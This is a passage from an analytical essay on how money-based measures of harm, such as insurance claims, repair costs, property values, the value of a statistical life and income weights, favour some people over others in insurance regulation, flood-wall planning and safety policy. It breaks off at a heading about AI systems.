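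The European Union applied solidarity to sex. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women but let member states make exceptions where reliable statistics showed different risks. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 21, 2012. Since then, insurers have not been allowed to charge a young woman less than a young man for new car insurance on the ground that young men's accidents cost more. The European Commission's guidance still lets them use other factors correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they predict risk in their own right. The ruling changed who pays but not the forecast of claims, and insurers may still use sex internally when working out how much money to hold in reserve.

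An American appeals court took the opposite approach to disability in 1999. The plaintiffs argued that their health insurance policies violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by capping payments for AIDS. The court held that the Act does not require insurers to make a policy equally valuable to disabled and non-disabled people. Such a cap also lowers the average payment, so an objective based on expected claims would count less harm to a person with AIDS once they reached the cap.

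Actuarial fairness can support a complaint of discrimination. Huskey and Wynn say that Black customers get a less valuable product. If two customers pay the same premium and face the same storms, but the insurer is less likely to pay one customer's claims in full, that customer pays more for each dollar of expected cover.

### Rules on insurers' algorithms

Colorado's SB 21-169 (2021) forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Its regulations require insurers to set up internal controls and document how they test for this discrimination. The rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and an amendment extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. In a 2023 draft of more detailed tests for life insurance, the state proposed estimating applicants'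 race from their names and addresses, which introduces errors.

Colorado's definition of unfairness uses claims as its benchmark. A model is unfair under the law if it produces a worse result for a protected group and the difference is larger than losses and underwriting costs can reasonably explain. If a group's premiums were 30% higher and its claims were also 30% higher, the model would probably pass. The law is therefore suited to catching the fault ProPublica reported. It would not catch claims that understate a group's injuries. If an insurer settled fewer of a group's claims, its own payment records would support lower forecasts for that group.

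Most other states rely on the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which state regulators use to coordinate. Its 2023 model bulletin states that existing laws on unfair discrimination apply to decisions insurers make with AI. The bulletin calls for a written programme for governing AI systems and encourages testing, but it has no force until a state adopts it, and even then it creates no new ban. The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to ask an insurer what AI systems it uses, for what decisions and with what data. In the State Farm case, more than a year passed before a court ordered the parties to establish those facts.

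The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers will have to examine training data for bias and allow for human oversight, and insurers will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The high-risk list does not include car and home insurance, so it would not cover a European counterpart of the software alleged in Huskey's case.

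### The American retreat from disparate impact

Huskey and Wynn's case depends on disparate impact, the kind of liability that HHS ended under Title VI. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations that December, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported similar steps by the Transportation and Education departments in June and July.

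These changes matter little to a home insurer, because Title VI applies only to programmes that receive federal money and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule does not cover insurance. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the rule, in force since July 21, 2026, removed disparate impact from the Bureau's lending regulations.

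The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule in 2013 on how to prove disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Insurance trade groups quickly challenged it in court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed a change that bears directly on insurers. It would delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to judges. A later HUD notice still described the deletion as a proposal.

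Deleting the regulations might weaken cases like Huskey's but would not end them, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself allows claims of disparate impact. The 2023 ruling against State Farm rested partly on deference to HUD's view that the Act covers insurance. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that judges owe no deference to an agency's reading of a statute. The trial court must still follow the 1992 appeals decision that applied the Act to home insurance, but a higher court could reconsider that decision.

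Some states intend to keep enforcing the older standard. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). For insurance, much will depend on state regulators, and the laws they enforce mostly require premiums to match expected claims.

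## Whom does an objective based on repair cost protect?

Expected claims leave out uninsured damage. A government agency planning a flood wall can avoid this problem by estimating the damage to every building in the water's path, insured or not. But the estimate is still in dollars, so expensive houses count for more.

### Two flood walls

Suppose neighbourhood A has 100 homes worth $600,000 each and neighbourhood B has 300 homes worth $150,000 each. Each neighbourhood can expect one flood that would destroy 20% of the value of its homes, and a $10 million wall would keep the water out.

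| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 100 | 300 |
| Value of each home | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss the wall would avoid | $12 million | $9 million |
| Cost of the wall | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net benefit | $2 million | −$1 million |

A government that builds only where the avoided loss exceeds the cost will build the wall in A but not in B, although B's wall would protect three times as many households. Each flooded household adds $120,000 to the total loss in A and $30,000 in B. If a flood is equally bad for both, the objective gives a household in B a quarter of the weight it gives one in A. A $10 million wall meets the test if it protects 84 homes in A, but in B it must protect 334.

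### How the Army Corps of Engineers chooses a plan

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds flood defences with state and local governments, which share the cost. GAO's *Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, examined eight studies that the Corps completed between 2015 and 2017. In each one the Corps followed the same six steps:

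1. Identify the flooding problem, the project's objectives and any legal or physical constraints.
2. Record present conditions in the area and forecast what would happen there without a project.
3. Draw up alternative plans. At least one must be *nonstructural*, such as raising houses or buying them out.
4. Evaluate each plan by comparing the forecast with it and the forecast without it.
5. Compare the plans with one another and with doing nothing.
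6. Recommend one.

Property values enter at step four. A computer program estimates flood damage for the year the project opens and for a later year, then fills in the rest of a 50-year period. Corps economists subtract the project's annual cost from its annual benefit. All eight studies counted reduced damage as a benefit, and four counted savings on emergency work such as evacuation and policing. A few added recreation or fewer traffic disruptions. None of the benefits measured in dollars covered deaths or injuries.

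The Corps recorded those elsewhere. Its 1983 guidelines divide a project's effects into four accounts: national economic development, environmental quality, regional economic development and "other social effects". Only the first two are compulsory. Health and safety belong to the fourth, which two of the eight studies left out. GAO also cites reports in which the National Academy of Sciences criticised the Corps for treating effects without a price as secondary.

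Leaving deaths out of the total can change which wall ranks first. Suppose each wall would prevent one death for every 300 households behind it, and planners value each death prevented at $10 million. B's wall would then be worth $19 million and A's about $15.3 million. Both would pass, and B's would rank higher.

Under the guidelines, the Corps must recommend the plan with the greatest net benefit in money, unless the Army's assistant secretary for civil works grants an exception. Five of the eight studies mainly followed this rule. One of the other three concerned Princeville, a historically Black town in North Carolina. The Corps had a plan with a net benefit of $306,000 a year, but it recommended another that would cost about $998,000 a year and bring benefits of $460,000. Its reasons included the danger to life, the town's history and how local incomes compared with the national average.

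Princeville shows that the Corps can protect a place that fails the cost-benefit test. But the town had a presidential council working on its future, and the plan needed the assistant secretary's approval. A local government that prefers a plan other than the one with the greatest net benefit must also normally pay the extra cost, which a poor town may not be able to afford.

### The case for repair cost

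Money spent on repairs is a real loss to the country, because the builders and timber used to restore a flooded house can't be used for anything else. A government with a limited budget therefore saves the most resources by building where the avoided loss is largest. On this view B's wall is a bad purchase, because it costs $10 million and saves $9 million. The government could instead promise to pay for all of B's repairs and still have $1 million left.

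This works only if somebody pays, as with the girl on the older bus whose parents might have preferred cash. Paying for repairs also doesn't compensate a household for the loss of a relative or a year in temporary housing.

The other reply is that the same dollar loss does more harm to a poorer household. A $30,000 loss is about seven weeks' income for a household with an annual income of $225,000, but eight months' income for one with $45,000. Standard benefit-cost analysis ignores this difference. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2024), it usually assumes that everyone values an extra dollar equally, whatever their income.

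If those are the typical incomes in A and B, a flood costs each household in A about six months' income and each household in B about eight months'. The losses per household are not very different on this measure. The neighbourhood totals are very different, at 53 years of household income in A and 200 in B, mostly because B has more households.

Measuring harm in dollars still requires a choice between market price and rebuilding cost. The price of a home includes the land, which is usually still there after a flood. Suppose land makes up $250,000 of the price in A, so a house there costs $350,000 to rebuild. In B, where demand is weak, houses might sell for $150,000 but cost $250,000 to rebuild. If flood damage equals 20% of the rebuilding cost, the avoided losses become $7 million in A and $15 million in B, and now only B's wall passes. Deducting for age and wear would reduce B's advantage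 if its houses are older. Rebuilding cost can therefore give poor neighbourhoods more weight than market price does, though it still favours people with bigger or better-finished houses.

### Who has gained from levees

Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeat home sales to estimate how levees the Corps had built since 1990 affected property values. The levees raised the value of homes in protected areas by about 3%. A levee can also push water towards unprotected land nearby, and homes exposed to this extra risk lost about 1% of their value. In total, protected homes gained $862 million and the others lost $631 million, so the losses offset nearly three-quarters of the gains.

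Bradt and Aldy found that lower-income households gained the most as a share of income, although the flood-wall example might suggest that richer households would. They also found little difference by race in the gains at the time of construction.

A gain can be progressive in this sense and still be much larger in dollars for the rich. A 3% rise adds $18,000 to a home in A and $4,500 to one in B, which at the incomes above is 8% of a year's income in A and 10% in B. The study also covers only places that got a levee. If the Corps had turned down many neighbourhoods like B, their residents would not appear in the results, so we can't tell from the study whether the selection rule favours expensive property. The finding is still evidence against the simpler claim that federal levees mainly benefit the rich.

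The extra flood risk lowered home values, and the loss was largest, as a share of income, for lower-income households. Counting this damage in dollars gives it little influence on the decision. Suppose A's wall would push water into B and lower home values there by 4%, or $6,000 for each of 300 households. Subtracting this $1.8 million loss leaves a net saving of $10.2 million, so A's wall still passes. Local governments may have even less reason to object, because 30% of the levee projects that Bradt and Aldy examined raised flood risk in a county other than the one they protected.

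The population also changed after construction. White and Asian households appeared more likely to move into the protected areas, Hispanic households appeared less likely to, and Black households appeared more likely to move into areas with added risk. Bradt and Aldy call this evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a levee that protects people of different races about equally when it is built may not do so 20 years later.

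Among projects with available construction costs, most cost more than their measured benefits, although federal policy aimed for benefits of at least 2.5 times the cost. The Corps may have overestimated benefits, or something other than the economic test may have decided which levees it built. Members of Congress authorise each project and take a close interest in where levees go. But the measured benefits came mainly from house prices, so they may not fully count the protection levees give to shops, factories and roads.

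### The rules in 2026

In 2007 Congress told the Army to revise the 1983 guidelines and to consider public safety and low-income communities when doing so. New federal guidelines followed in 2013 and 2014, but congressional reports accompanying the annual budgets directed the Corps to keep using the old ones. After Congress passed another law in 2020, the Army published new procedures in the Federal Register in December 2024.

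Under the *Corps of Engineers Agency Specific Procedures* (eCFR, 2024), the Corps should aim for the greatest "net public benefits", including social and environmental ones. Planners must put a money value on each effect where they can, measure it in another unit where they can't, and describe it if neither is possible. They must evaluate significant risks of death and injury under each plan. Income weighting, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer household, is optional.

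These procedures were still in the federal code on July 16, 2026, according to eCFR's *Objectives and applicability*. But they would probably not help neighbourhood B, because they generally exempt projects with a federal investment below $15 million.

In February 2026 the Army also changed the order in which the Corps works on projects. Of seven priorities, life safety now comes first, property protection fourth and local infrastructure last, according to a summary of the Army's memos by the consultancy ESA (2026). A wall that prevents deaths should therefore come ahead of one that only saves property, however valuable the property is. But the memos also shift lower-priority work to local sponsors and require sponsors to show early that they can pay their share, which ESA warns may filter out those that can't. A poor town could then lose its place in the queue even if the Corps weighted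 its houses the same as everyone else's.

A project must now also pass an early test. Under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army (Civil Works)'s *Interim Federal Interest Determination (FID) Guidance* (2026), the local Corps commander has 45 days and $100,000 to judge whether the project's benefits are likely to exceed its costs. The commander must consider social and environmental benefits but rely on existing information as far as possible. Property values are easy to look up, so the judgment will probably depend heavily on them.

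Some alternatives to walls have become harder to get. In August 2025 the Corps paused final reports on projects involving nonstructural measures "at scale", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Corps Provisions in Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026). The pause would matter to B if raising its houses, a nonstructural measure, cost less than a wall. Bills in both chambers of Congress supported such measures, but neither had passed by September 1, 2026.

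Avoided damage is still the most prominent figure for large projects. A $10 billion plan to protect Boston, with $41 billion in expected savings, qualified for a 65% federal contribution in 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *Boston's $10B coastal resilience infrastructure plan wins access to billions*). The ratio of savings to cost, about four to one, would be the same whether the money protected a few expensive buildings or many cheap ones.

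FEMA, which funds flood protection through grants, changed its benefit-cost analysis in 2024. It added income weights and cut its discount rate for future benefits from 7% to 3.1%, according to *FEMA Streamlines Benefit-Cost Analysis in Hazard Mitigation Grant Programs* (2024), a notice from the Association of State Floodplain Managers. The engineering consultancy WSP called the lower rate critical for communities with low property values, where projects are harder to justify.

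The lower rate lasted less than a year. On April 8, 2025, the White House budget office revoked the guidance behind it, and FEMA went back to 7% for every project it had not yet funded, according to ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* (2025). In April 2026, the consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) was still telling applicants to expect 7%. It is less clear whether FEMA still applies the income weights, because the rollback notice covers only the discount rate.

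The same discount rate applies to rich and poor places, but raising it can make a poor place's project fail the cost-benefit test. Suppose the flood in the example comes once every 15 years on average and the walls last 50 years. A's wall would prevent an average of $800,000 of damage a year, and B's $600,000. At a discount rate of 3.1%, those savings are worth $20.2 million and $15.1 million today, so both walls pass. At 7%, they are worth $11.0 million and $8.3 million, and only A's wall passes.

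### Repair bills and injuries in crashes

In a flood, deeper water usually means both a larger repair bill and more danger to the people inside. In a road crash, a larger repair bill can come without more danger. The front of a modern car crumples to absorb the impact, so the damage that makes the repair expensive also helps to protect the driver. A bumper full of sensors may cost thousands of dollars to replace after a minor collision in a car park that hurt nobody.

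The value of the car also limits the recorded loss. If a crash destroys a $3,000 car, the loss recorded for it is about $3,000, however badly the driver is hurt. A pedestrian has no vehicle to repair, so their injuries add nothing to the recorded loss.

Suppose a city can afford to rebuild only one of two junctions. At the first, drivers of new cars have 40 slow collisions a year, with repairs averaging $8,000 and no serious injuries. At the second, drivers hit ten pedestrians a year, four of whom break a leg. Repairs there average $1,500 a car. The yearly repair bills are $320,000 and $15,000, so a city that minimizes repair cost will rebuild the first junction. An automated car with the same objective, if it had to hit either a pedestrian or a parked van, would hit the pedestrian.

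Repair bills give some information about injury, because a larger bill usually means a harder impact among cars of the same model and age. But a city would have to compare only similar cars to use that information, and it would still need police or hospital records for pedestrians.

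## Should every person's harm carry the same value?

Repair bills, insurance payouts and court awards measure the cost of making up for a loss. Unequal sums can be fair for that purpose because, when an earner dies, a family that lived on $200,000 a year loses more money than one that lived on $30,000. That does not mean a city should work harder to keep the first family's earner alive.

### Compensation and prevention

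A court sets compensation after someone is hurt, by deciding what would replace the loss, whereas prevention requires deciding beforehand whose risk to reduce. Income is only part of what people can lose in an accident. Someone who dies at 40 also loses half a lifetime, which no award can return.

Measuring harm only by lost earnings leads to absurd decisions. A retired woman of 80 has no wages to lose, so a planner who minimized lost earnings would spend nothing on keeping her alive. Until about the early 1980s, American regulators came close to this by valuing a prevented death at the income the person would have earned, as courts do in wrongful-death cases.

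An economist could reply that lost earnings are a real loss, which prevention avoids. That is a reason to add earnings to the other harms, not to replace them. Suppose an accident would leave either the lawyer or the cleaner unable to work, with lost earnings of $5 million for the lawyer or $750,000 for the cleaner. If the pain and disability would be equally bad for both, and a planner values them at $5 million for each person, the totals are $10 million and $5.75 million. The lawyer's injury then counts about 1.7 times as much as the cleaner's, compared with about 6.7 times on earnings alone.

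Damages awards are the wrong figures to use for prevention, but this alone doesn't show that the lawyer's and the cleaner's harms should count equally. If an award would fully replace the lawyer's pay, the lawyer's household would be no poorer, and whoever paid the award would lose the extra $4.25 million. Protecting the lawyer first would then mainly save the payer money. If nobody would pay, the lawyer's household would lose more money than the cleaner's, and the planner would have to decide whether that made its harm greater.

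### The value of a statistical life

Most regulators now use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay

100,000 × $100 = $10 million

and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The VSL is therefore $10 million. Nobody in the calculation has agreed to die for that sum.

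*The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) describes two ways to estimate what people would pay to avoid a risk. One is to look at wages. If workers receive an extra $900 a year for taking a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $9 million. The other is to ask people directly, for instance about a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer from arsenic in their drinking water. Wages reflect real choices, but jobs differ in many ways besides danger, and workers may misjudge the risk. Surveys can isolate the risk, but the questions are hypothetical.

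American agencies rely mainly on wages to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once valued a life at $6.1 million because workers earned about $61 more a year for each extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The early wage studies Sunstein lists put the VSL between $0.7 million and $16.3 million.

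Willingness to pay rises with income because a poorer household has to give up more important things to buy the same safety. Someone on half the average income might pay $50 to remove the risk in the example, which would make their VSL $5 million. A planner who used each person's own figure would count the poorer person's death as half as bad as an average earner's.

American agencies nevertheless use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone in the country at a given time. Sunstein (2023) reports in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that supporters say this respects people's equality, takes harm to poor people as seriously as harm to rich people, and builds some redistribution into regulation. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, gives a rough sense of how much redistribution. If willingness to pay rises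 in proportion to income, the common VSL is 1.9 times the VSL of workers at the 10th percentile of income, 1.4 times that of workers at the 25th, 1.3 times that of the median Hispanic worker, and 1.2 times that of the median Black worker.

### Who pays for the safety?

Sunstein used to firmly oppose using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. In *Are Poor People Worth Less Than Rich People* (2004), he called this "a serious mistake", and in *Valuing Life* he argued for a lower VSL in programmes that mainly benefit the poor, except where other people pay.

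His argument starts from cases where the people who benefit from a rule also pay its full cost, and it doesn't depend on thinking that poor people matter less. Suppose a rule removes a 1-in-100,000 risk from drinking water and adds $100 to each customer's water bill. If each customer would pay only $60 to remove that risk, the rule leaves them $40 worse off by their own judgment. They might have spent the money on food, or on avoiding a 1-in-10,000 risk. Forcing them to buy the extra safety also overrides their right to run their own lives.

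Heinzerling (2007), in *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, discussed Sunstein's example of poor people who would want $120 of health insurance but could afford only $60. She objected that "willingness to pay" had quietly become ability to pay. Sunstein accepts that willingness to pay depends on wealth. He replies that making poor people spend $120 does not make them richer, and that a government that wants to help should subsidize them.

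He seems right about the water bill, as long as customers understand the risk. But few of the decisions discussed so far resemble that case. The residents of a street do not pay the full cost of a road-safety crew, and people who live beside a truck route are not customers of the company that sends the trucks.

In a 2023 article, Sunstein considers how the effect of using one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone depends on who pays for the protection. He imagines poor people with a VSL of $1 million, rich people with a VSL of $20 million, and a government that uses $10 million for both. A poor person would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk. If the government funds the protection, it will spend up to $100 to remove that risk, and the poor person gains. If the government makes car buyers pay for a safety feature, a poor buyer may have to spend $100 on something worth $10 to them.

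Pollution rules are harder to judge because their costs and benefits are both spread across many people. In one of his examples, a rule costs $800 million and produces $1 billion in benefits, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But poor people bear 49% of the cost ($392 million) and receive 2% of the benefits ($20 million).

Respect for people's own trade-offs therefore supports unequal values mainly where people buy their own protection, and gives little support to an objective that distributes protection someone else pays for. As Sunstein acknowledges, a poor community might still prefer $100 in cash to $100 of safety. But a planner deciding which of two streets to send a crew to has no cash to offer instead, and the crew costs the same on either street.

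### Deaths in rich and poor countries

The best-known public dispute over valuing lives unequally was about the second assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 1995. One chapter added up the monetary value of the expected damage from climate change, including deaths. The studies it reviewed valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest, because people there could pay less to avoid a risk.

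The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, attacked the figures, and so did delegates from several developing countries. The economists who wrote the chapter, led by David Pearce, declined to change it. Governments instead stated in the official summary that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

The lower figure could help a poor country decide how much of its own money to spend on safer roads. Climate change is different because rich countries produced most of the past emissions, and the people at risk in poor countries are not choosing how much protection to buy. The amount they would pay to avoid the damage is therefore a weak guide to how much damage others should be allowed to do to them.

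In 1997, Pearce, Fankhauser and Tol returned to the problem and showed that an analyst could correct for unequal incomes by giving more weight to losses in poorer countries. They also showed that a common value per death was compatible with many, but not all, reasonable assumptions about welfare.

The United States still assigns different values to deaths in different countries. Viscusi notes that when the EPA estimated the damage from carbon emissions in 2022, it used the American value of a statistical life (VSL) for American deaths and an income-adjusted figure for deaths in other countries.

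### Weighting dollars by income

The income weights in the Army's and FEMA's flood rules are examples of *distributional weights*, multipliers that make a poorer person's dollar count for more. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, explains that the same effect on someone's life is measured as fewer dollars when that person is poor, and that the weights correct for this.

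The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of new rules. In November 2023, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) offered them a formula for the weights:

w = (y / y_med)^(−1.4)

Here y is the median income of the group affected and y_med is the median income of the whole country. The exponent means that a 1% rise in someone's income lowers the value to them of another dollar by about 1.4%. The weight is about 2.64 at half the median income and 0.38 at twice the median, so a $100 loss counts as $264 for the poorer group and $38 for the richer one. *Updating Circular A-4* (McKenney, 2023) gives an example in which a group at one-fifth of the median gets a weight of 9.52, about 25 times that of the group at twice the median.

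OMB pointed out that an ordinary analysis also uses weights, because adding up everyone's dollars gives each dollar a weight of one. Agencies could choose whether to use the new weights. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies had to publish the ordinary totals either way.

In the flood-wall example, if the national median income were $75,000 and households with that income paid for the walls, the weights would reduce neighbourhood A's avoided loss from $12 million to $2.6 million and raise B's from $9 million to $18.4 million. Only B's wall would then pass.

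Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, wanted the weights removed. He argued that neither economists nor the public agreed on them. Economists can estimate how much less a dollar matters to a person as they get richer, but they have no reliable way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He also thinks nobody outside OMB could reproduce the figure of 1.4. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis also opposed the weights.

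His most practical objection is that the weights can justify wasteful spending. With a national median of $75,000, a household earning $25,000 gets a weight of about 4.7. If its house is worth $25,000, the weighted value is $116,400, and a government could justify spending $100,000 to protect it. The owner would surely rather have $70,000 in cash, which would also cost taxpayers less.

This works only if somebody actually pays, as with paying for neighbourhood B's repairs instead of building its wall. The argument about comparing people also applies to ordinary totals if the analyst treats them as a measure of welfare. Defenders can answer that these totals measure only whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers.

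Viscusi would rather have agencies report the effects of each rule on a standard set of income groups and let elected officials decide whom to favour. Agencies would have to do much more than they do now. McKenney cites a review of 24 major rules from the Obama years, none of which had a full quantitative analysis of who benefited and who bore the costs. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, adds that agencies often ignore requirements in existing guidance and need more data and trained staff to meet them.

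### Why the weights did not apply to deaths

If agencies had multiplied a common VSL by these weights, they would no longer have valued all deaths equally. With a VSL of $10 million, preventing the death of someone with half the median income would have been worth $26.4 million, compared with $3.8 million for someone with twice the median income. OMB told agencies not to do this, reasoning that a common VSL already includes the weights.

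To see why it might, start with each person's own VSL instead of the common one. Suppose it equals

$10 million × (y / y_med)^η

where η, the income elasticity, is the percentage by which someone's VSL rises when their income rises by 1%. Multiplying this by the distributional weight gives

$10 million × (y / y_med)^(η − 1.4)

OMB assumed that η was 1.4. At that value, the exponent is zero and every death counts as $10 million, whatever the person's income.

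Viscusi complained that the draft ignored the redistribution already built into a common VSL, but he does not accept the fix because most wage studies put η well below 1.4. Many estimates are close to 0.6, and agencies often use 1.0 when they update the VSL for economic growth.

| Income elasticity (η) | Weighted value of a death at half the median income | Weighted value at twice the median income |
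|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $17.4 million | $5.7 million |
| 1.0 | $13.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 1.4 | $10 million | $10 million |

With either of the lower elasticities, an agency that applied the weights consistently would do more to prevent a poor person's death than a rich person's. Viscusi doesn't want that, because he favours one value for everyone when public money pays for safety. OMB could have exempted deaths from the weights because it thought each death should count the same. Instead, it derived the equal value from estimates of what people will pay, so that value depends on two uncertain numbers being the same.

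The weights became available for most proposed rules in March 2024 and for other final rules in January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the circular and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register (2025), *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). OMB did so in February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025). A companion circular on federal spending contained the same weights until OMB's director revoked it on April 8 (Vought (2025), *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

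### Priority to the worse off

OMB's weights gave everyone's wellbeing the same importance and adjusted only for how much wellbeing a dollar buys. *Prioritarians*, among them the legal scholar Matthew Adler, think a gain in wellbeing itself matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

This strengthens the case for protecting poor people from financial losses. The result is less obvious for deaths, because someone with a worse life also has less wellbeing to lose. For example, two people aged 40 might have 4 and 8 units of wellbeing a year. Their lifetime totals would be 160 and 320 if they died now, or 320 and 640 if they both lived to 80.

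A planner who adds up wellbeing will count the better-off person's death as twice as bad, because it destroys 320 units instead of 160. A planner who adds up the logarithms of lifetime wellbeing, which gives some priority to the worse off, will count the deaths equally, because surviving would double each person's lifetime total. A planner who gives the worse off even more priority, such as by adding up −1 divided by each total, will count the worse-off person's death as twice as bad as the other's.

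Caring about total wellbeing does not imply that every life has equal value, and giving priority to the worse off implies it only if that priority happens to have the right strength. People who believe in equal value usually hold it as a separate principle, much as they believe in one vote per person without measuring what each voter stands to gain.

### Refusing to price lives

Some critics object to putting any price on a death. In 1978 the philosopher John Broome considered a project that will certainly kill one person, although nobody knows which. Each of 100,000 people might accept $100 to face the risk, so the death appears to cost $10 million. But if everyone knew who would die, that person would probably refuse any compensation, however large. The two cases differ only in what people know, and Broome argued that not knowing who will die could not make the death acceptable.

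Defenders of the VSL answer that governments choose between risks, and that people accept small risks every day for modest benefits. This explains why the method seems natural for a road that slightly raises the chance of accidents. The answer is less convincing for a project so large that somebody is sure to die. Broome's later work still compares lives, but by the good they contain instead of by money.

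Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman also object to putting a dollar value on a life, which they consider arbitrary or worse. But if an agency stops assigning a dollar value to deaths and still assigns one to everything else, deaths count as zero in the total.

Since the 1990s the EPA had put a money value on the deaths and illnesses its air rules would prevent. It stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in January 2026, in a rule that weakened limits on gas turbines and other fossil-fuel turbines at power plants, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency still estimated the cost to industry, which Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* puts at about $22.6 million a year. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, three deaths a year would outweigh that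 cost, but the published total doesn't include deaths.

The EPA said its past estimates were too uncertain, and that it would keep quantifying emissions but not value their effects until it trusted its models enough to do so. It did not object to pricing lives in principle, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, according to ABC News (2026). Newsday reported that the EPA also complained that single estimates without ranges had given the public false confidence, which is a reason to publish ranges. OMB's 2023 circular, by then revoked, had told agencies not to leave out an effect simply because it was highly uncertain.

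Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the change covers two pollutants, so it does not end the use of the VSL across the government. But one of them, fine particles, had accounted for about half of the monetized benefits of all federal regulation. Researchers outside the agency still do the calculation. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

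### Lives, life-years and quality-adjusted life-years

Even people who agree that everyone should count equally have to decide what to count. They could give the same value to each life, to each year of life, or to each *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY). A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

Suppose a city can afford one of three safety programmes. The first would save three people aged 75, each with 10 years left at a health score of 0.8. The second would save two disabled people aged 35, each with 25 years left at a score of 0.6. The third would save one healthy person aged 35 with 45 years left at a score of 1.

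| People the programme would save | Lives | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people aged 75 | 3 | 30 | 24 |
| Two disabled people aged 35 | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| One healthy person aged 35 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

A city choosing among these programmes will save the older people if it counts lives, the disabled people if it counts life-years, and the healthy person if it counts QALYs. None of these measures uses anyone's income.

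Supporters of counting life-years argue that death at 35 takes away more than death at 75. They can add that everyone who lives long enough is both young and old, so favouring the young need not treat anyone worse over a whole life. That defence does not extend to race, sex or lifelong disability. Yet counting life-years can still value people differently by race if the analyst uses a separate life table for each race. With figures that courts have used, saving a 20-year-old Black man would count as 53.7 years and saving a 20-year-old White man as 57.5. Using a single life table for everyone would avoid this difference.

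Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) work well for comparing treatments. If a drug raises a patient's health score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, it produces two QALYs, which a health service can compare with what another drug would produce for the same money. But the score of 0.6 also means that keeping the patient alive for a year counts as only 0.6 of a year. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone who already has the misfortune of being ill or disabled then gets lower priority for rescue. Raising the score to 1 would fix this, but curing the condition would then appear to do no good. An analyst can avoid both problems by counting every year of life saved as a full year and using health scores only to value improvements in health.

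Willingness to pay does not settle the choice of unit either. Viscusi notes that people's own VSL rises from youth to middle age and then falls, whereas the number of years they have left falls throughout. Regulators have also struggled to defend age differences in public. Sunstein's 2013 article quotes the EPA's scientific advisers, who acknowledged criticism of the agency for considering lower values for some ages and attributed it to poor communication. The critics may have understood the proposal and disagreed with it. OMB's final 2023 circular mentioned QALYs as one way to value health but left out much of the draft's discussion of lives and life-years, because economists had not settled the question.

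## How do AI systems acquire unequal weights?

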